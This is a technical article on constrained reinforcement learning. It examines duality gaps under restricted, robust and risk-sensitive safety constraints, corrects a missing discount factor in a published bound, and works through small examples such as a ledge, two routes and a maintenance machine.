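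These runs used a table with separate numbers for each cell, which a softmax turned into action probabilities. Such a table can approximate any randomized policy that depends only on the current cell as closely as desired. Paternain and colleagues then grouped cells into blocks and used the same action probabilities throughout each block. The gap grew as the blocks became coarser, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

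That failure occurs even though Slater's condition holds in every one of these classes. However coarse the blocks are, an agent can almost always move left and so almost never cross a bridge, which means every class contains a strictly safe policy. The coarsest class instead lacks a good way to reach the goal.

### Close to every policy

Paternain and colleagues measure how much a class leaves out with a single number, ε. A class is ε-universal if, for every randomized policy π, it contains a policy π_θ with

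Σ_a |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| ≤ ε in every state s.

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The sum is 0 if the two policies give each action the same probability in that state and 2 if they never choose the same action there. If π always holds on to a rail and π_θ lets go with probability 0.001, the sum is 0.002, because π_θ puts 0.001 less probability on holding on and 0.001 more on letting go.

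A small difference at each step can lead the agent into different states, so errors build up. At the first step both policies start from the same state distribution, so their distributions over state-action pairs differ by at most ε. Each later step adds at most ε for the new choice of action. As before, moving through the same transition probabilities cannot enlarge an existing difference. After t steps the difference is therefore at most (t + 1)ε. The occupancy measure gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so

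Σ_{s,a} |q_π(s, a) − q_θ(s, a)| ≤ (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t (t + 1)ε = ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.002 becomes an occupancy error of up to 0.2.

This also limits the difference in total reward, because V_r is 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of q(s, a)r(s, a). If no single reward exceeds B in absolute value, the two total rewards differ by at most Bε/(1 − γ)². If all rewards lie between 0 and B, the bound is half of that. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so π_θ gains as much share on some pairs as it loses on others, and only the gains can raise the total. The same argument applies to cost. Below, E_r and E_c are the bounds for reward and cost.

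### A missing factor

The theorem compares two numbers: P*, the best safe reward over all randomized policies, and D_θ*, the dual value when the class is ε-universal. Let B_r and B_c bound the rewards and costs, and let λ_ε be the optimal multiplier for the full class after a slight tightening of the limit. The 2019 paper prints

P* ≥ D_θ* ≥ P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε/(1 − γ).

The upper bound holds because removing policies can only lower the dual function. The lower bound holds because the class contains a policy within ε of the best response at each λ, so restricting the class lowers D(λ) by at most E_r + λE_c. Subtracting λE_c has the same effect as tightening the limit by E_c. The loss is therefore at most E_r + λ_ε E_c, which has (1 − γ)² in the denominator rather than 1 − γ.

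The paper drops the factor in its appendix. Paternain and colleagues define values as plain discounted sums but normalize occupancy measures to add up to 1, so converting between them takes a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They include this factor when proving the zero duality gap but omit it in the proof of this theorem, when they write the difference between two Lagrangians as an integral over occupancy measures. The later journal version, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019), omits the factor at the same step and gives the same bound.

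The following process shows that the printed bound is false. An agent stands on a ledge and at each step either holds on or lets go, which is irreversible. Each step on the ledge gives a reward of 1, and each step after the fall incurs a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the cost limit is 5. Always holding on gives a discounted reward of 100 at no cost, so P* = 100.

If each action must have a probability of at least 0.0005, the policy class is 0.001-universal. Its best policy earns 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9995) = 95.3 and has a cost of 4.7. The limit does not bind, so λ = 0 solves the dual problem and D_θ* = 95.3. The multiplier λ_ε is also 0, and the printed bound implies that D_θ* is at least 99.9. With the missing factor restored and the halving for rewards between 0 and 1 applied, the bound is 95, close to the true value.

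The squared factor also appears in bounds from other papers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds the difference between two policies' discounted totals, and the term for the change in visited states grows as 1/(1 − γ)². *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses occupancy measures without the factor 1 − γ, and its error bound has (1 − γ)² in the denominator.

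The correction doesn't change the theorem's main idea, because the loss still shrinks in proportion to ε. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the printed error is too small by a factor of 100.

### One irreversible slip

Whether a restricted class contains a strictly safe policy depends on its lowest achievable cost. On the ledge, if the agent lets go with probability at least p at every step, that lowest cost is

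1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For p = 0.001, the lowest cost in the class is about 9.0. The limit is 5, so the class contains no safe policy, although the full class contains one with a slack of 5. Dual descent then raises λ by at least 4η in every round, without bound. For p = 0.0005, the lowest cost is about 4.7, so Slater's condition holds, but with a slack of only 0.3. The class contains no safe policy once p exceeds about 0.00053, or one slip in 1,900 steps.

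The error bound gives a general test. Suppose the full class contains a policy π̄ with slack ζ, and the restricted class contains a policy π_θ within ε of it. Then

V_c(π_θ) ≤ V_c(π̄) + E_c ≤ d − ζ + E_c,

so π_θ is strictly safe whenever ζ > E_c. With several costs, the same π_θ works for all of them if each slack exceeds the corresponding error. On the ledge, ε = 2p and E_c = p/(1 − γ)² = 10,000p. The test therefore guarantees a strictly safe policy for any p below 0.0005, not far from the true threshold of 0.00053.

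Paternain and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse. They argue that if the restricted problem has no safe policy, then no policy at all can have a slack of B_c ε/(1 − γ), so the theorem's lower bound is minus infinity and holds trivially. This argument also fails because of the missing factor. For p = 0.001, their threshold is 0.2 and the full class has a slack of 5, yet the restricted class has no safe policy.

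How small p must be depends heavily on the discount factor. In the table below, the limit is always 5% of the largest possible cost.

| Discount factor | Limit | Lowest cost at p = 0.001 | Lowest cost at p = 0.0005 | Largest p with a safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0058 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 0.00053 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 500 | 333 | 0.000053 |

A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to slip and raises the cost of each slip. If the agent could climb back, a longer horizon would only add chances to slip. Achiam and colleagues start from a known identity that makes this exact. The change in total cost equals 1/(1 − γ) times the extra cost of the new policy's actions, averaged over the states it visits. Suppose a slip on the ledge costs 1 for a single step and the agent then returns to its place. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the lowest cost falls from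 9.0 to about 0.1.

The test ζ > E_c is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is based on the worst case among processes with the given discount factor, and many classes that fail it still contain a strictly safe policy, including the coarse gridworld classes.

### Where slips come from

Many training methods make the agent choose at random on a fixed fraction of steps to keep it exploring. Suppose that fraction is 1% and the agent picks uniformly among four actions, one of which is letting go. Then p is at least 0.0025, and the lowest cost on the ledge is about 20. Turning off exploration after training removes this lower limit, but during training the measured cost includes the random slips, so λ can keep rising even though a safe policy exists when exploration is off.

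A softmax policy has no fixed floor on its action probabilities unless something limits the network's outputs. With two actions, the output for holding on must exceed the output for letting go by at least 7.5 to bring p below 0.00053.

In continuous action spaces, networks often output the mean of a Gaussian from which the agent draws its action. If the spread is fixed, the mean must stay about 3.3 standard deviations away from any fatal action to keep the risk below 0.00053. With a variance of 0.5, that distance is 2.3.

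The experiment in the journal version used a Gaussian policy with that variance in both directions and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent had to cross a 10-by-10 field with five obstacles, avoiding each with 99.9% probability. Its average safety met the requirement after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. The policy class was far from universal but contained safe policies for this field, though it might have contained none if the agent had needed to fit through a narrower passage.

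Missing information about the state can do more damage than random noise. Suppose an agent alternates between two ledges that look the same to it. Moving left is fatal on one, and moving right is fatal on the other. If the agent has no memory, it must use the same action probabilities on both, and its expected cost is at least 97 out of 100. An agent that could tell the ledges apart would have a cost of 0.

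The loss is smaller if the hidden information matters less. Ying and colleagues consider a network of n agents in which each sees only the states of agents up to κ links away. They start from full-state policies that depend less on more distant agents, so that ignoring everything beyond κ links changes each agent's action probabilities by at most cφ^κ, with φ below 1. The resulting occupancy error is at most ncφ^κ/(1 − γ)², and each extra link of visibility multiplies this bound by φ. Comparing the corresponding cost error with the slack shows how far the agents must see.

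### A safe policy is not enough

Even when a strictly safe policy exists, missing information can create a duality gap, just as a ban on randomizing can. In this example, the two-route agent makes two moves instead of one. Moving right twice crosses the unsafe bridge, with reward 1 and cost 1. Moving up twice crosses the safe bridge, with reward 0.2 and cost 0. One move in each direction leads to a dead end with no reward or cost. The cost limit is again 0.25, and there is no discounting.

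An agent that can tell the cells apart moves right first with probability 0.25 and then repeats its first move. It earns 0.4, the same as in the two-route problem. If a coarse grouping puts all the cells in one block, the agent moves right with the same probability y both times. Its cost is y² and its reward is

y² + 0.2(1 − y)².

The best safe choice is y = 0.5, which earns 0.30. Always moving up is strictly safe, with a slack of 0.25. The coarse class has the same dual function as the full class, because it contains both "always right" and "always up", and at every λ one of them is a best response. So D_θ* = 0.4, and the duality gap is 0.1.

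Occupancy measures show what went wrong. If two states s and s' look the same, the probability of each action a must be equal in both, which gives

q(s, a) · w(s') = q(s', a) · w(s),

where w is the total share of time in a state. This condition is quadratic, like the one for independent agents, and averaging two solutions can break it. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe the reachable set for such agents in general. They prove that it is the solution set of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, whose degrees depend on how much of the state the agent can observe. With full observation it is the familiar polytope. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) uses this description to search for the best policy by polynomial optimization.

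The ledge has the reverse problem. Reward and cost always add up to 100, so the reachable pairs form a line segment, which is convex, but for p = 0.001 the whole segment lies above the limit. A policy class must therefore both contain a strictly safe policy and have a nearly convex set of reward-cost pairs.

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues compares D_θ* with P*, the best safe reward in the full class, so it does not directly measure the second requirement. In the two-move example both values are 0.4, so the theorem's loss is zero, even though no safe policy in the restricted class earns more than 0.30. *Model-Free Learning of Optimal Ergodic Policies in Wireless Systems* (2019) draws this distinction and calls the gap within the restricted class a nontrivial problem.

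For an ε-universal class, the same approximation also bounds that gap if ζ > E_c. The class contains a policy within ε of the best unrestricted policy for the tighter limit d − E_c. Its cost is at most d, so it is safe, and its reward is at least v(d − E_c) − E_r. Tightening the limit lowers the best reward by at most λ_ε E_c, where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier at the tighter limit, so this policy's reward is at least P* − E_r − λ_ε E_c. Since D_θ* is at most P*, the class's own duality gap is at most E_r + λ_ε E_c. An ε-universal class with a small enough ε therefore meets both requirements.

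### How small is "almost"?

The 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues introduces its theorem with a heading that says there is (almost) no price for using a parametrized policy. In the published reviews, one reviewer called this an exaggeration. The reviewer argued that ε/(1 − γ) could be large, since discount factors are usually close to 1, and that networks in practice rarely get as close to a target function as approximation theorems say they can. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that the paper's measure of distance is milder than the usual one, but noted that it still takes the worst case over all states and continued to find the heading too good to be true.

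The missing factor makes this objection much stronger. To guarantee an error of at most 1 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, ε must be 0.0002 or less in every state, including states the agent almost never visits.

The gridworld fits the theorem badly for the same reason. With four actions, ε is 1 for blocks of two cells, 4/3 for three, and 1.5 for four or more, although Paternain and colleagues describe coarser blocks as larger values of ε. It is at least 1 whenever two cells share a block, because some policy takes different actions in them and any shared set of probabilities differs from that policy by at least 1 in one of the cells. Occupancy measures never differ by more than 2, so for γ of 0.5 or more the bound is no tighter than that limit once any two cells share a block, and it cannot explain why the measured gap kept growing.

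The policy class only needs to imitate the best responses well in the states they visit, because the proof uses no other policies. A block that covers a straight stretch of the route does not hurt the imitation, but one that covers a turn can make it fail.

The gridworld was a result of the review process. Another reviewer asked for experiments, and the authors replied, in a response posted by NeurIPS, that they would include a numerical section.

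In their closing discussion, Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in the literature are not necessarily universal. The approximation theorems they cite show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function of the state. But if the network outputs only the mean, or the mean and variance, of a Gaussian, the agent's actions still follow a Gaussian. Suppose the best policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A single Gaussian can match one side and miss the other, which gives an ε of about 1, or it can spread over both, in which case the agent sometimes hits the obstacle. Adding parameters does not help, because the network needs a different kind of output, such as a mixture of several Gaussians.

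### Later results for general classes

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) still rely on ε-universality in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, which extends the theorem to constraints that give extra weight to bad outcomes. They assume outright that the restricted class contains a safe policy, which avoids the faulty argument about infeasible classes. But they state the loss as order ε/(1 − γ) for plain discounted sums, so their bound needs the same correction.

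*Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) argues that its duality gap is nearly zero because deep networks can model any policy to within a stated accuracy. This is plausible for a network that outputs a separate probability for each of finitely many options, but it does not follow for one that outputs a mean and a variance.

Long-run averages have no discount factor, so the error bound needs a different multiplier. Kahe and Kebriaei bound the occupancy error for a team of agents by a constant κ* times ε. They also show that the joint policy's ε is at most the sum of the individual agents' ε values, so each agent in a larger team needs a more accurate policy to keep the same bound.

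Other work does not require a zero duality gap in the restricted class. Ding and colleagues prove that, for general smooth parametrizations, their primal-dual method converges up to an error caused by the restricted class. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) uses strong duality only for the set of all policies, and proves only an upper bound on the optimal multiplier for the restricted class.

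*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* measures expressiveness by the average squared error over the states an optimal policy visits, rather than the worst-case error over all states. This error is zero for complete classes, such as tabular softmax policies, and can be small for rich neural networks. For a restricted class, it can stay positive no matter how long training runs, and its size may depend on the slack.

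## A safety limit that must hold in the worst case

The proofs of strong duality assume that reward and cost are averages under one fixed set of transition probabilities. An agent trained in a simulator may later face different probabilities. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because its training model was wrong.

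A robust constrained problem is defined over a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. A policy's score is its lowest expected reward over this set, and its highest expected cost over the set must stay within the limit. Slater's condition then no longer guarantees a zero duality gap, even if the process is finite and the policy class includes every randomized policy.

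### A machine with an unknown success rate

In the maintenance problem, each attempt to start maintenance succeeded with probability 0.5. Ma and colleagues let the probability of failure lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, so the success rate s has the same range. The discount factor is still 0.5, and the agent still tries with probability x at each working step. For a given s, the discounted times at work and in maintenance are

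V_0 = 1/(0.5 + 0.25sx)  and  V_1 = 0.5sx/(0.5 + 0.25sx).

The agent maximizes V_0 while keeping V_1 at least ρ. A high success rate takes the machine away from work more often, so the worst case for V_0 is s = 0.75. The worst case for V_1 is s = 0.25. The two worst-case totals are

V_0 = 16/(8 + 3x)  and  V_1 = 2x/(8 + x).

| x | Worst-case time at work | Worst-case time in maintenance |
|---|---|---|
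| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8/19 = 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| 8/17 = 0.471 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

With a known success rate, some x always matched the average of two policies in both totals, but here no x matches the average of never trying and always trying. That average is 1.727 at work and 0.111 in maintenance. To get 1.727 at work, x can be at most 0.421, which guarantees only 0.100 in maintenance. To guarantee 0.111 in maintenance, x must be at least 0.471, which leaves only 1.700 at work.

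To find the primal value, eliminate x from the two totals:

V_0 = 3/(1 + V_1) − 1.

Time at work falls as maintenance rises, so the best safe policy has V_1 = ρ exactly, and

P* = 3/(1 + ρ) − 1 = 2 − 3ρ/(1 + ρ).

For the dual, the Lagrangian is

3/(1 + V_1) − 1 + λ(V_1 − ρ).

This is convex in V_1, so its maximum is at one end of the range, either V_1 = 0 (never trying) or V_1 = 2/9 (always trying). Hence

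D(λ) = max( 2 − λρ, 16/11 + λ(2/9 − ρ) ).

If ρ is between 0 and 2/9, the first expression falls with λ and the second rises. They meet at λ = 27/11, which gives

D* = 2 − 27ρ/11.

At ρ = 0.1, the primal value is 1.727 and the dual value is 1.755, so the duality gap is 0.027. The policy of always trying guarantees 0.222 of maintenance, a slack of 0.122, so Slater's condition holds. The gap is zero at ρ = 0 and ρ = 2/9 and positive everywhere between them. It is never much larger than 0.027, but no choice of λ removes it.

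Ma and colleagues illustrate their result with ρ = 1 and report a gap of 21/22. That example doesn't work, because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of maintenance. At ρ = 1, the formula for the best policy gives x = 8, which is not a probability. Since no policy is safe, P* is minus infinity. D* is also minus infinity, because both expressions in D(λ) decrease without bound as λ grows.

If we put ρ = 1 into the formulas anyway, the primal value is 1/2 and the dual value is −5/11, which is 21/22 lower. Weak duality forbids this. The error is easy to miss because Ma and colleagues define the gap as primal minus dual, so a genuine gap would be negative in their notation. The number 21/22 appears in both the main text and the appendix of a version that already corrects a different proof. Their theorem that robust problems can have a duality gap is still true, and any ρ strictly between 0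 and 2/9 gives a valid example.

### Two occupancy measures for one policy

For fixed transition probabilities, a policy has one occupancy measure, and both reward and cost are linear in it. In the uncertain machine, the same policy has one occupancy measure for s = 0.75, which determines the reward, and another for s = 0.25, which determines the maintenance time. The set of occupancy measures for each value of s is convex. But the policy that matches the average of two policies' occupancy measures for s = 0.75 is not the policy that matches their average for s = 0.25. The same mismatch occurs when reward and cost have different discount factors.

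In larger problems, the worst transition probabilities can also change with the policy. Wang and colleagues pair each policy with the transition probabilities that are worst for it, and show that the resulting occupancy measures can form a nonconvex set. The machine example has a duality gap even without this complication, because the worst success rate for each total is the same for every policy that ever tries maintenance.

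If only the rewards and costs are uncertain, Slater's condition still guarantees a zero duality gap. With fixed transition probabilities, each policy has a single occupancy measure q, and its worst-case cost is the largest of several linear functions of q, so it is convex in q. Similarly, the worst-case reward is concave in q. The earlier policy-mixing argument therefore still applies.

### Who proved what

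Wang and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that strong duality may fail, although Ma and colleagues write that the method assumes it. Wang and colleagues had expected a zero duality gap until they found their example of a nonconvex set. They worked on the dual problem anyway and proved that their algorithm reaches a safe stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help. Such a point need not be an optimal policy.

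Wang and colleagues also show that Slater's condition still bounds the multiplier. The earlier bound holds even when there is a gap, with D* in place of P*:

λ* ≤ (D* − V_r(π̄))/ζ.

For the machine with ρ = 0.1, the policy of always trying gives (1.755 − 1.455)/0.122 = 2.45, which is λ* = 27/11. A finite multiplier is therefore not evidence that the duality gap is zero.

In 2024, Arnob Ghosh pointed out that the usual convexity argument fails in robust problems. That left open whether another argument might work, a question the machine example settles. In the same year, however, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues proved in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that the duality gap is zero. According to Ma and colleagues, they did so by changing the policy class so that the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and keeps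 it until the end.

The machine example shows why both results can be right. Suppose the agent draws "always try" with probability 0.45 and "never try" otherwise. This guarantees 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1 of maintenance and an expected 1.755 at work, which is the dual value. The initial draw makes the optimal value a concave function of the safety limit, as it did for deterministic policies.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) object in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the proof by Zhang and colleagues treats the average of several policies' Lagrangian values as the value of one averaged policy, though the two can differ. For example, averaging the action probabilities of the two machine policies with the same weights gives x = 0.45, which earns 1.711 instead of 1.755. The objection rules out replacing the draw with a single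 averaged policy, but it does not affect an agent that draws a policy and sticks to it. Such an agent has to store every policy it might draw, which takes a lot of memory if each is a large neural network.

Little is still in dispute. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that strong duality can fail for ordinary policies. Ghosh's co-authors on it include two researchers who also co-wrote the 2024 strong-duality paper.

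### A fixed price no longer gives an ordinary problem

The Lagrangian method loses a second advantage in robust problems. When the transition probabilities are known, fixing λ gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. When the reward and the cost have different worst cases, the Lagrangian is a sum of values from two different environments, and no single reward function produces it.

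Gradient methods can then get stuck. At λ = 2.8 and ρ = 0.1, the Lagrangian of the machine is 1.72 for never trying and 1.80 for always trying, but it dips in between, so an agent that starts at x = 0 and takes small steps uphill never leaves. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues prove that the loss can be large. For any discount factor γ above 0, they construct a process with two possible sets of transition probabilities in which a policy looks best among its neighbours but is worse than the optimum by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.7 out of a possible 10.

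Ghosh's alternative, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues describe it, is to penalize only the excess over the limit and give no bonus for unused allowance:

maximize V_r(π) − λ·max(0, V_c(π) − d).

In the machine with ρ = 0.1, this works for any λ above 30/11 (about 2.73). The best policy for the penalized problem is then x = 0.421, which is also the best safe policy. The duality gap disappears because the penalty is no longer linear in the cost. But the penalized problem is still not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and Ghosh assumes an outside procedure can solve it. Small uphill steps from x = 0 succeed only if λ is above 3.

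### Methods without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues propose Rectified Robust Policy Optimization, which has no multiplier. The algorithm keeps a target for the reward and a tolerance δ. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and costs of the current policy, and then does one of three things:

- If a cost exceeds its limit by more than δ, it changes the policy to lower that cost.
- If the costs are acceptable but the reward is more than δ below the target, it changes the policy to raise the reward.
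- If everything is within tolerance, it saves the policy and sets the target to the reward just achieved.

After T rounds, the expected reward of the saved policy is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the best safe reward, and the policy exceeds any limit by at most δ, which is also O(1/√T) + O(c). Here c is the most that the probability of any event, given a state and action, can differ between two members of the uncertainty set. The first version of the paper left out the c term. The authors added it to repair the proof after a discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview showed that the proof used a bound that fails when a certain quantity is negative.

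The correction matters because more training does not reduce the O(c) error. In the uncertain machine, c is 0.5, so unless the constant in front of it is very small, the guarantee allows an error far larger than the duality gap of 0.027. The theorem also requires every policy to spend at least a minimum share of time in every state. This condition fails in the machine because an agent that never tries maintenance does not reach every state. The authors suggest starting from random states to meet it.

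The experiments are more encouraging. In a small gridworld that becomes slippery after training, the method learned a longer route that stayed safe, while a version that ignored uncertainty learned the shortest one. This shows the benefit of planning for the worst case, but not of avoiding the dual. A simulated running robot with an energy limit provides a more relevant test, in which the method earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual algorithm.

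The epigraph method of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues treats the reward as one more constraint. For a target reward y, it looks for the policy that minimizes

max( y − V_r(π), V_c(π) − d ).

If the minimum is zero or less, some safe policy earns at least y, and the target can go up. Otherwise, the target must come down. Repeatedly halving the range of possible targets converges to P*, whether or not strong duality holds. In the machine with ρ = 0.1, a target of 1.70 is achievable for any x between 0.421 and 0.471. A target of 1.75 requires x to be at most 0.381, which is too little maintenance. The search converges to 1.727.

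The hard part is minimizing the maximum for a given target. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues took gradient steps on whichever term was larger. They claimed that this always succeeds, and that the whole method comes within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations. They later withdrew this result in an erratum. In the proof, they had confused a set of gradients with the set of their weighted averages. If two worst cases push the policy in opposite directions, neither gradient is zero, but a weighted average of them can be. The algorithm can then stop at a bad policy.

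*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this failure with three states, two actions and two possible sets of transition probabilities. The failure occurs even without a cost limit, when the agent only minimizes its worst-case cost. Always choosing one action costs 0.1, and always choosing the other costs 0.505. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, because any change that lowers the cost under one set of probabilities raises it more under the other. A gradient method that starts at the second policy and takes small enough steps therefore stays near it forever.

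Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. This holds even if the uncertainty set is finite and rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. With several limits, deciding whether any safe policy exists is also NP-hard. With a single limit and a rectangular set, a designer can still check Slater's condition by using dynamic programming to find the lowest worst-case cost.

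The hardness result also raises doubts about the method of Ganguly and colleagues, which avoids searching over targets by minimizing the larger of a scaled-down objective and the worst excess. They claim that when the slack is known, the method finds a safe policy within ε of the best in about 1/ε² steps. But they require the optimal policy itself to be strictly safe, a much stronger condition than Slater's. Their condition fails for the machine at every ρ between 0 and 2/9, because the best policy does exactly the required maintenance. They also claim that if small violations are acceptable, about 1/ε⁴ steps are enough without knowing the slack. With several limits, that would conflict with the hardness result unless the number of steps also grows very quickly with problem size.

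On four test problems with a discount factor of 0.9, the method took 49 to 177 seconds, compared with 191 to 454 seconds for the epigraph method. Ghosh is an author of both this paper and the 2026 paper with the hardness result.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Even when the transition probabilities are known, a designer may care about the worst outcomes as well as the average cost. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β, which is the average cost over the worst fraction β of outcomes. At β = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as β shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst possible cost.

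If the agent in the two-route problem takes the fast route with probability p, the CVaR of the cost is p/β, capped at 1. A limit of 0.25 then allows p up to 0.25β, so the best safe reward is 0.2 + 0.2β.

The dual value is 0.4 for every β. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is convex in p, so the best response is always one of the pure routes, and each pure route has a CVaR of 0 or 1 that does not change with β.

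| Limit of 0.25 applies to | Largest safe p | P* | D* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average cost (β = 1) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| worst half of outcomes | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| worst tenth of outcomes | 0.025 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| every outcome | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The safe route has a slack of 0.25 in every row, so Slater's condition holds throughout. Strong duality fails because a mixture of two policies can have a higher CVaR than the average of their separate CVaRs. With β = 0.5, the CVaR is 0 for the safe route and 1 for the fast one. An even mixture has a CVaR of 1 rather than the average of 0.5, because the worst half of its outcomes consists entirely of fast trips.

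Lee and colleagues recover strong duality by rewriting the risk measure with an auxiliary number t. For a cost C,

CVaR_β(C) = min_t ( t + (1/β)·E[max(0, C − t)] ).

Once t is fixed, the expression inside the minimum is an ordinary average. The designer can replace each step's cost c(s, a) with

c_t(s, a) = t + (1/β)·max(0, c(s, a) − t)

and solve a standard constrained problem. If that problem has a strictly safe policy, its duality gap is zero. In the two-route problem with β = 0.5, the best choice is t = 0. The fast route then costs 2 instead of 1, the best multiplier is 0.4, and both the primal and dual values are 0.3.

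In what they call a partial Lagrangian relaxation, Lee and colleagues first fix t, then find the multiplier and the policy, and search for the best t in an outer loop. This order is essential because if the agent instead chooses t together with the policy after seeing λ, the dual value in the example goes back to 0.4. The result also requires Slater's condition to hold for every t in some range that includes the best one, so a single strictly safe policy for the original problem is not enough. In the example, the range from 0 to 0.2 works because the safe route's adjusted cost is t, which stays below the limit of 0.25.

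The same approach works for optimized certainty equivalents, a broader family of risk measures that includes CVaR. For processes with several steps, however, Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the costs of individual steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, rather than to the total cost of a run. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 at every step on 1% of its runs has the same distribution of step costs as one that incurs a cost of 1 at a random 1% of steps on every run. Either both policies satisfy the constraint or both violate it, even though the first concentrates all the harm in a few runs. Limiting the total cost of the worst runs requires a different method.

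### Limits on every run

In the last row of the table, every run must stay within the limit. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a version for processes with many steps, in which the cumulative cost must never exceed a budget. They give the example of a car, which cannot run without fuel even if it would have enough on average.

Randomizing no longer helps when every run must stay within the budget. If a randomized policy meets this limit, so does each action it might take, and the agent can take the best of them. McMahan and Zhu use this argument to turn any safe randomized policy into a deterministic one that earns at least as much. In the two-route problem, the agent must therefore take the safe route and earns 0.2, the same as when only deterministic policies were available.

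Losing randomization makes the problem hard. An agent that sees one item per step and must keep the total cost of the items it takes within the budget faces the knapsack problem again, but it can no longer take part of the last item by randomizing. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number rewards and costs. With two or more budgets, even finding a safe policy is NP-hard.

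Small changes in the budget can also have large effects. In the two-route problem, for example, the best reward jumps when the budget reaches 1. McMahan and Zhu point out that such jumps rule out the usual linear programming approach.

One solution is to include the cost so far in the state. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can accept whenever that cost was 0 and earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that doesn't remember it must always refuse and earns nothing.

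If the state includes the cost so far, the designer can remove every action that might break the budget. The remaining problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, which needs no multiplier and no strictly safe policy. However, tracking the cost increases the number of states. If each of 100 steps has a whole-number cost from 0 to 10, there are at most 1,001 possible totals. Costs with many decimal places can produce far more.

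In that case, McMahan and Zhu round the running total and allow the agent to exceed the budget slightly. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget. The algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as the largest possible cost is not too large compared with the budget or the size of the problem.

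## Finding a safe policy once the right price is known

Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a designer needs a policy. Even when given the exact optimal Lagrange multiplier, a solver may return a policy that violates the safety constraints.

In the two-route problem, every probability p of taking the fast route is a best response at the optimal multiplier of 0.8. A solver may therefore return p = 0, which earns only 0.2, or p = 1, whose cost is four times the limit.

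Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such ties are common. When the duality gap is zero, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is a best response to λ*, but other policies may be best responses too. Finding a best response is an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic solution. So if the constrained problem can be solved only by randomizing, at least one best response is a deterministic policy that either breaks the limit or earns too little reward. The difficulty disappears only when the best response is unique.

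### Dual descent on the two routes

When the fast and safe choices tie, dual descent alternates between them. With a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at 0, each fast choice raises λ by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and each safe choice lowers it by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

| Round | λ before | Choice | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 0.075 |
| 11 | 0.750 | fast | 0.825 |
| 12 | 0.825 | safe | 0.800 |
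| 13 | 0.800 | safe (a tie) | 0.775 |
| 14 | 0.775 | fast | 0.850 |
| 15 | 0.850 | safe | 0.825 |
| 16 | 0.825 | safe | 0.800 |

From round 13 on, the algorithm repeats a four-round cycle of one fast choice and three safe ones, so the cost and reward averaged over each cycle are optimal. But stopping the algorithm at any one round gives either "always fast" or "always safe". A smaller step keeps λ closer to 0.8, but each round still chooses one of these two policies.

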